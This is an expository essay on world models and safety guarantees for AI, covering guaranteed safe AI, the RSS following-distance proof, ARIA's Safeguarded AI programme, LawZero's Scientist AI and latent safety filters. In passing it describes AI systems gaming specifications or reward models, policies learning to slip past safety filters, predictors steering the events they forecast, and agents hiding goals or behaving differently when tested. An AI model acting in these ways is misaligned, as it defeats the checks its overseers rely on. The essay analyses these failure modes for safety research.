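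A designer could avoid these problems by fixing the ontology in advance. The goal would then always be well defined, but de Blanc observes that such an agent is not very powerful. It may also be unsafe, since the diamond maximiser went wrong because it could consider only indivisible atoms. Uber's fixed list of goals for pedestrians shows that a fixed ontology can have serious consequences even without new physics.

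A compromise is to keep some levels of the model stable and let others change. The robot could keep drawers and glasses in its model while it revises its theories of runners, hinges and friction, as long as the model specifies how the levels are related. Arbital gives the example of an aeroplane, which engineers describe in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a general way to combine such levels with probabilities, but the problem is more manageable if routine revisions leave certain levels intact, or if programmers can review revisions quickly enough.

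In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano objected that the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is. In his view, defining valuable things by hand in a fixed ontology won't work anyway, and an agent that has learned what "programmer" means could use the same learning process to find programmers under a new physical theory. This is a strong objection to handwritten definitions, especially now that language models learn many concepts from text. But his later work on the human simulator shows that a learned concept can match people's answers in every case they can check and still be wrong. If all the robot's examples of open drawers have the panel attached, it could learn that "open" refers to the panel, and its answers would be correct until a panel came off.

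## What does a safety proof over a world model establish?

If the kitchen robot's world model is a program, a replay check can test it on recorded pulls, and a proof can cover every pull the model allows, including those at speeds nobody has tried. Suppose the model contains the rule that a glass on the worktop breaks only when the robot pulls faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the robot's software limits every pull to 0.25. A short proof then shows that intact(glass) stays true however long the robot works. If thin glasses actually break at 0.2, the proof is still valid for the model, but the robot can break a thin glass.

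### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building safety-critical AI systems around guarantees of this kind. In this framework, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible, an upper bound on its probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier does more computation.

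Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, for example that no motor command exceeds a limit. The rule "never break a glass" concerns outcomes, so checking it requires a model of what motor commands do to glasses. The agent can be a network that no one can interpret, because the verifier checks only the agent's behaviour against the model.

A proof certificate is a proof written so that a simple program can check it. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, but people have to trust the checker and understand the theorem.

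### Keeping a safe distance

Driving has one of the best-known specifications over explicit objects. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) look for an alternative to proving safety through miles driven. They aim for at most one fatal accident in a billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

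Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), includes a rule for following another car in the same lane. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if it speeds up throughout its response time while the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The smallest safe gap is

> d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or more, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max.

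Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the response time is 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². Then

> d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

In the first second the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The front car stops after 25 metres, so a gap of 56.5 metres is just enough.

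The proof for a whole journey works by induction. While the gap is safe, the rear car can drive in any way. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has one second to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst behaviour during that second, so the cars cannot collide in this episode. The next episode also starts from a safe gap, so the same argument applies to every episode.

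In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their proof relies on the fact that, after every step, the rear car's stopping point is not beyond the front car's. Coming up with this condition takes insight, but checking that each permitted action preserves it is mostly algebra.

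### What the proof needs

Each number in the formula is an assumption about cars, drivers or roads. If one is wrong, the rear car may need more room than the rule gives it:

| What actually happens | Gap needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 56.5 |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73.4 |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 76.7 |

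With a gap of 56.5 metres, if the front car brakes harder, the rear car could hit it at about 6 metres per second. A designer could guard against this by raising b_max. But if b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every moving car as stationary, and the gap grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because they determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

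The proof also assumes, less obviously, that the rear car's minimum braking, b_min, is smaller than the front car's maximum braking, b_max. Suppose instead that b_min is 8 m/s² and b_max is 4. The formula gives a safe gap of only 1.25 metres, but in the first second the rear car can travel 21 metres while the front car travels 18, so they collide. The formula compares only where the cars finally stop, which is enough when the assumption holds. Otherwise, the cars can touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this condition in the middle of their proof. Strauss and Mitsch had to list it among the conditions of their theorem, which would be false without it. Formal checking is useful here even to someone who doubts the rest of the model, because it requires a hidden condition to be stated explicitly.

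RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within the model's limits. It can't rule out all accidents, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

### The car nobody detected

The formula takes the front car's position and speed as given. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the model contains no lorry and the planner doesn't compute a safe distance from it. The car can then hit the lorry while the statement "this car keeps a safe distance from every vehicle in its model" remains true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, by testing it on recorded data and having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Those measures may work well, but the evidence for them is statistical, and the theorem about following distance doesn't strengthen it. Detection isn't always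 enough either, since in the Tempe crash the sensors detected the woman but the software predicted the wrong path for her.

Other vehicles can hide an obstacle even from perfect sensors. Suppose the car follows a van at 56.5 metres, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. Ignoring the van's length, the following car has 56.5 metres in which to stop, but it would need 81.5 if it sped up during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s². In that case it would hit the stationary car at about 14 m/s.

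RSS lets the following car assume that this won't happen, because a van that had kept a safe distance could have stopped behind the obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such a crash may have no clear culprit. They consider the assumption necessary because always leaving room for a hidden stationary car would require much larger gaps than drivers normally keep on motorways.

A car can check some of its assumptions while it drives. Strauss and Mitsch use the formal model to derive monitors that compare successive measurements. If the car in front slows by 10 metres per second in one second, no behaviour in the model explains the change, and the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such moments, because switching off a moving car's software would be dangerous. But the alarm may come too late for any controller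 to avoid a crash, and if the sensors miss a lorry, the monitors have no measurements of it to compare.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to discount a guarantee for possible errors in the model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε, the chance of a model error, is 1 in 10,000 per second. After an hour of driving, the guaranteed probability of safety has fallen to about 70 per cent. Guaranteeing at most one failure in a billion hours this way would require ε to be below about 3 in 10 trillion per second. Most model errors won't cause a crash, so the real risk may be much lower, but the proof doesn't show how much lower. Somebody also has to estimate ε from experience, which brings back the problem of testing for very rare events.

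### How much do people have to audit?

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Human auditing is part of the definition of one grade on each scale:

| Component | Grade defined by human auditing | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 3: domain experts have fully audited its causal models | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
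| Specification | 5: AI assembles it from parts that people have audited | 7: it encodes everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 10: people can read, understand and check the proof | 10 |

A grade 2 world model, one grade below the audited model, is machine-learned, and developers test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists wrote. Grade 4 requires a proof that the model correctly simplifies the laws of physics. On the specification scale, RSS fits grade 3, a handwritten rule for a limited property. A logical formula that relies on a neural network to recognise drawers and glasses is at grade 4. A proof at that grade could show that the robot never breaks anything the network recognises as a glass.

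Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers to reach at least grade 8, which requires a known bound on how much of the system's behaviour the verifier has covered after a finite time. They add that people don't need to read a formal proof if a small trusted program can check it. No similar program can check whether a world model describes a real kitchen. The scales set out what people should audit, but they don't measure how many errors an audit would catch.

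### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024), proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that would let an autonomous agent act only within specifications it had been proved to meet. General-purpose AI models would help experts write the world models and specifications, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify.

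The thesis called these mathematical models a "root of trust". Teams of people would have to audit them, so the modelling language had to be readable as well as suitable for proofs. Dalrymple planned three strands of work, each meant to answer a common doubt:

| Strand | Doubt it was meant to answer |
|---|---|
| Modelling tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system couldn't compete economically |
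| Applications | Nobody would use one |

Dalrymple also argued that countries could rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards if the work took less than 15 years and captured more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

ARIA changed the programme's plan because AI improved faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models would probably soon acquire many of the skills a dedicated team would have developed, so the agency had cancelled the main machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity.

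In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient.

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might show someone reviewing RSS the two cars 1.25 metres apart. Other choices will need discussion as well as counterexamples, such as the choice of baseline in Ammann's example specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

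The results so far mainly concern software. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. That is strong evidence that proofs can keep hackers out of software, but it doesn't show that a helicopter won't crash. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for its own programme, the agency is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. One of the earlier teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled those chains mathematically. It is now developing and testing systems with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet reported a physical system running under a quantitative guarantee, or a measurement of how well people find errors in specifications.

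### Can a formal model describe enough of the world?

Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing computer of NASA's Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. Such a check can rule out design errors for every permitted input, but it can't rule out a defective transistor or a torn parachute. Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI expect the same limit in every system, with proofs covering the code and only estimates available for the physical world.

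Critics doubt above all that anyone can model the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a system that verifies whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds responds that biologists don't know what about 40 per cent of RNA does, and that the calculation would also require quantum chemistry. Even perfect knowledge of biological laws would not be enough without detailed measurements of the body the sequence might affect.

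Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee instead of invalidating it. They add that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

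The last reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI system might predict the world accurately using a model that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either readability or accuracy. They propose modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. RSS does this well. It covers any braking by the car in front up to 8 m/s², without predicting when the driver will brake. This requires a larger gap between cars, which is tolerable on a road. But for a DNA sequence or a political message, a set that includes every plausible effect could be so wide that the verifier would approve almost nothing.

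A narrower specification can avoid that problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A designer could prove, without simulating a human body, that a machine rejects every sequence on a list. The proof would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list.

Supporters of formal methods also point to bridges, which rarely collapse even though engineers design them with imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of American bridges built in the 1870s fell within ten years, and that better theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This shows that a model can be very useful without being complete. But bridge engineers add safety margins and want their bridges to stand. An AI planner may search for any design that satisfies the rules as written, including one that exploits a gap in them,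 as the planner did when it drove a cart into a wall missing from its model. Design rules that work for well-intentioned engineers may therefore need much more checking before they can constrain a planner.

Matching a proof to a machine is also difficult. The user of a kitchen robot could check a certificate and still not know whether the robot contains the motor, sensors and software that the certificate describes. Ammann treats this as an open problem for the programme. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from simple sensors and processors that reveal tampering, each with its own proof. This design might show that the robot's parts are genuine, but not that its model of glass is right.

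The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools for writing verified programs but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them. His evidence includes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Arithmetic defines addition exactly, so nobody had to check the specification against the world. A proof that a robot never breaks a glass would need a definition of "broken" that covers chips and hairline cracks, and a way to detect them.

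## Can goals be stated and checked without built-in structure?

Some researchers hope to avoid writing formal definitions of words such as "broken". They use ordinary sentences as the variables of a world model, attach safety limits to learned vectors, or infer an agent's predictions from its behavior.

### Sentences as variables

On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that kept only text notes performed almost as well as one with a checked program, so ordinary sentences can hold a useful model. Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, uses such sentences as the model's variables. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*,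 the Predictor gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05.

Language models also produce probabilities, but for the next piece of text, so they learn what people are likely to write. To separate this from what is true, LawZero would rewrite the training data in two forms. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that somebody said something:

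> The kitchen scale showed 212 grams.
>
> The shop's website stated in 2026: "This glass is unbreakable."

The second record is true even if the glass breaks. During training, the Predictor must also give a probability to the claim inside the quotation marks. Suppose 5 per cent of glasses are unbreakable, and shops call 90 per cent of those unbreakable, along with 10 per cent of the others. The probability that this glass is unbreakable is then

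> (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

This is a small example of a Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by updating prior beliefs on evidence. The Predictor is trained to give the posterior for every question, given all the data and a prior that favours short causal descriptions of the world. A second network, the Explainer, generates statements relevant to a question, such as "the glass is tempered". The Predictor assigns each statement a probability and uses the statements in its answer, and an inspector can read them.

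An inspector can therefore ask whether the middle drawer is locked, even though nobody put locks in an ontology. A person or the Explainer still has to think of the question. Where people later learn the truth, they can audit the probabilities by checking whether statements given a probability of 0.7 turn out true about 70 per cent of the time, as they should. Auditing is much harder for intentions, or for damage that no camera shows. Bengio and colleagues expect "the glass is intact" to keep its ordinary meaning in such cases because one shared meaning explains the data most compactly, but they admit that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* accepts that the system may withhold what it knows, but argues that people can trust it when it is highly confident.

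Stating a goal or a limit takes one sentence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio argues that nobody needs a mathematical formula for harm, because an ambiguous sentence makes the Predictor less certain. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 40 per cent probability that "broken" includes hairline cracks. A pull that is certain to cause a hairline crack, and nothing worse, then has a 40 per cent probability of breaking the glass, which is enough for a cautious system to reject the pull. But Bengio and colleagues concede that a description of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

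### What LawZero has proved

A predictor can be accurate by influencing the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. To avoid rewarding this, developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and are not allowed to select a version based on the effects of its answers. The Predictor can still predict those effects if asked.

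A guardrail uses these predictions to decide whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The guardrail compares the risk of harm from releasing the answer with the risk from withholding it. If the latter were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

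Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a set limit despite the guardrail. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every step of training

> probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes that a finite C exists. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both numbers are small.

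On C, they argue that training gives no reward for causing harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

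That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the number could be very different. If one untrained Predictor in a thousand had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least one in a thousand. Training might remove the flaw, since the design requires harm-related questions to carry weight in the training objective, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

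The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, so an honest Predictor may approve a pull that breaks thin glasses if its data contain no sign of the danger. The theorem does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes or from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for rewriting the data but give no finished algorithm and report no trained Predictor.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

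A short program could turn the Predictor into an agent. The program would query the Predictor for the probability that each available action opens the middle drawer without breaking the glass, then choose the action with the highest probability. A person could easily see that the robot pulled slowly because the Predictor gave slow pulling a probability of 0.9 and fast pulling 0.7. It would be harder to find out why the Predictor gave those numbers, though the Explainer might supply some of the reasons.

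Bengio intends to build such agents. He told 80,000 Hours that he would train the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, so that this part doesn't learn to exploit questions the guardrail answers unreliably. He says the same mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but the published theorem covers only the Predictor. That limit matters because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects economic pressure to favour autonomous agents even if systems without goals can reach superhuman performance.

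Critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is so clear. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 summary of an earlier version of the proposal, one commenter describes a network that classifies chess moves by quality. If somebody relabels its outputs as moves, the same network plays chess. Another participant replies that training matters more than labels, and that a system rewarded for a company's share price over several years is much more likely to become a dangerous agent than one scored directly on each answer. This comparison seems right, but a third point in the discussion complicates it. If less agentic training needs more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation might bring back some of the agency.

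The commenter who raised the chess example also worries that several world models might fit the data equally well, leaving a superintelligent system free to choose among them. The new proposal defines a single target, the posterior, which averages over such models. But a network that only approximates the posterior still has some freedom, which the theorem addresses only through C and R.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't learn causes without acting or making causal assumptions. Such a system would face the same problem as the robot whose recordings contained slow pulls only with thin glasses. Commenters replied that some assumptions are easy to supply, for example that causes usually precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The data can also include experiments that people have carried out. The essay's other objection is harder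 to answer. A system asked how to cure cancer might truthfully describe a plan that involves building an agent, and the guardrail would have to detect the danger in that plan.

When a prediction affects its own outcome, several answers can be correct, which leaves another choice open. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct. In LawZero's design, explicit rules outside the Predictor choose among such answers, for example by preferring the safest. Heitzig instead proposes that the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. In simple cases, the set is the interval between the probability if the system gives no answer and the value reached by repeatedly updating the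 prediction to account for its own effect. If the start-up had a 0.3 chance without an answer and the updates led down to 0.1, the system would report the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. This removes the system's choice, but the interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which would also have been correct if announced.

### Safety limits on learned states

Yann LeCun's design for "objective-driven" AI represents the world model's state as a learned vector. A planner searches for actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost, which includes fixed safety costs and a cost for failing at the task. A designer can write a cost for high motor speed directly, but a cost for broken glass has to be a function of the vector's unlabelled numbers.

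Latent safety filters learn such a function from examples. Nakamura and colleagues developed them in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) for failures that are hard to describe formally, such as spills and toppling objects. People label examples of failure, and a classifier learns a margin m(z) that is negative when the state z looks like one. The filter then needs to know whether the robot can still avoid failure in the future. In its basic form, this is

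> V(z) = min(m(z), highest V that any action can reach next)

Suppose a glass is standing on the worktop while the robot pulls a drawer:

| State of the glass | Margin now | Highest V reachable next | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wobbling | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Tipping over | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The tipping glass hasn't broken, so its margin is still positive, but no action can save it. If the robot's usual policy proposes a pull that would tip the glass, the filter replaces it with the action that leads to the highest V. The filter can therefore intervene while the glass is only wobbling.

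In simulation, the filters performed about as well as versions with access to the true state, and better than other safe-control methods. On a real robot, they prevented spills whether a learned policy or a person was in control. This is good evidence that a robot can stay within a limit nobody has written in symbols. But V depends on a learned classifier and learned predictions, and Nakamura and colleagues leave statistical or theoretical assurances to future work.

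V gives the model's estimate of how close the robot is to failure, but doesn't identify which failure. The labelled examples are more informative because they are the closest thing to a definition of failure. If a reviewer finds no chipped glasses among them, that is a possible gap, though only tests will show how the classifier treats a chip. Comparing V for the proposed and substituted actions shows that the filter predicted a failure, but not whether it was responding to the glass or to a shadow. If a policy later learns to get its actions past the filter, it may find states the classifier misjudges, as the drawer-opening robots did with their reward model.

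### Recovering a model from choices

An agent may also have a policy but no separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves that an investigator can recover a model of the environment from such a policy if it is good enough at a wide range of goals.

The recovery works by offering the agent choices that depend on a probability. Suppose a fast pull opens the drawer with probability 0.7, and the investigator gives the robot this goal:

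> Either switch on the green lamp and then have at most k of 100 fast pulls open the drawer, or switch on the red lamp and then have more than k of the pulls open it.

The robot has to choose a lamp before it pulls. If k is 50, more than 50 successes are very likely, so a competent robot chooses red. If k is 90, it chooses green. A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 70, which reveals that a pull succeeds with probability 0.7. The investigator doesn't need to look inside the network or watch the pulls. The investigator builds a complete table of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state.

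The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it achieves every goal at least half as often as the best possible agent would. It can choose the wrong lamp only when the two outcomes are fairly close in probability, so it must switch somewhere between k = 68 and k = 72. An agent that can handle longer goals reveals a more accurate model. With only 10 pulls, a perfect agent would switch at the same point whether the true probability was 0.66 or 0.73.

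The original theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and doesn't choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these conditions. It shows that agents that act randomly also contain a model, although randomness might have let them manage with less knowledge, much as a randomised test for prime numbers uses simpler mathematics than a deterministic one. The paper also proves the result for less general agents.

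The recovered table is interpretable only if its states are interpretable. The investigator has to supply states such as "drawer open" and "drawer shut" before asking about them, so the method recovers probabilities but does not identify the states. Even 100 states and 10 actions give 100,000 possible transitions, and each transition takes about seven questions to find its switching point among 101 values of k. A camera can produce far too many different images to treat each as a state.

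An auditor can compare the table with recorded pulls, but the table shows what the robot's choices imply about the kitchen, and the network may compute those choices in some other way. The method also starts from a known goal. A robot that secretly preferred green lamps would give misleading answers, as would one that recognised the test and behaved differently. The theorem rules out both by assuming that the agent performs well on the goals it receives, so it can't reveal a hidden goal.

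### Adding a new limit

Suppose the user finds scratches on the cabinet and wants the robot to stop making them. With explicit predicates, a programmer can add scratched(cabinet), train a detector for it and forbid actions that make it true. The change is visible in the goal, and the rules about drawers and glasses stay as they were. The programmer can test the new rule on recorded pulls or prove that the planner follows it.

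Scientist AI would need only a new sentence, and it might already have learned what causes scratches. But the user would have no finite set of rules to read and no transition program to run. The user can ask the Predictor about scratches in as many ways as they like, but the answers come from a network that nobody can check line by line.

To add the limit to a latent safety filter, someone would have to collect examples of scratches, label them and retrain the classifier. The new limit would have no separate name or variable, so the developer would also have to test whether the filter still prevented spills. A model recovered from behaviour offers no way to add the limit. It could show whether the robot expects a fast pull to scratch the cabinet, but only if the investigator's list of states distinguishes a scratched cabinet from an undamaged one.
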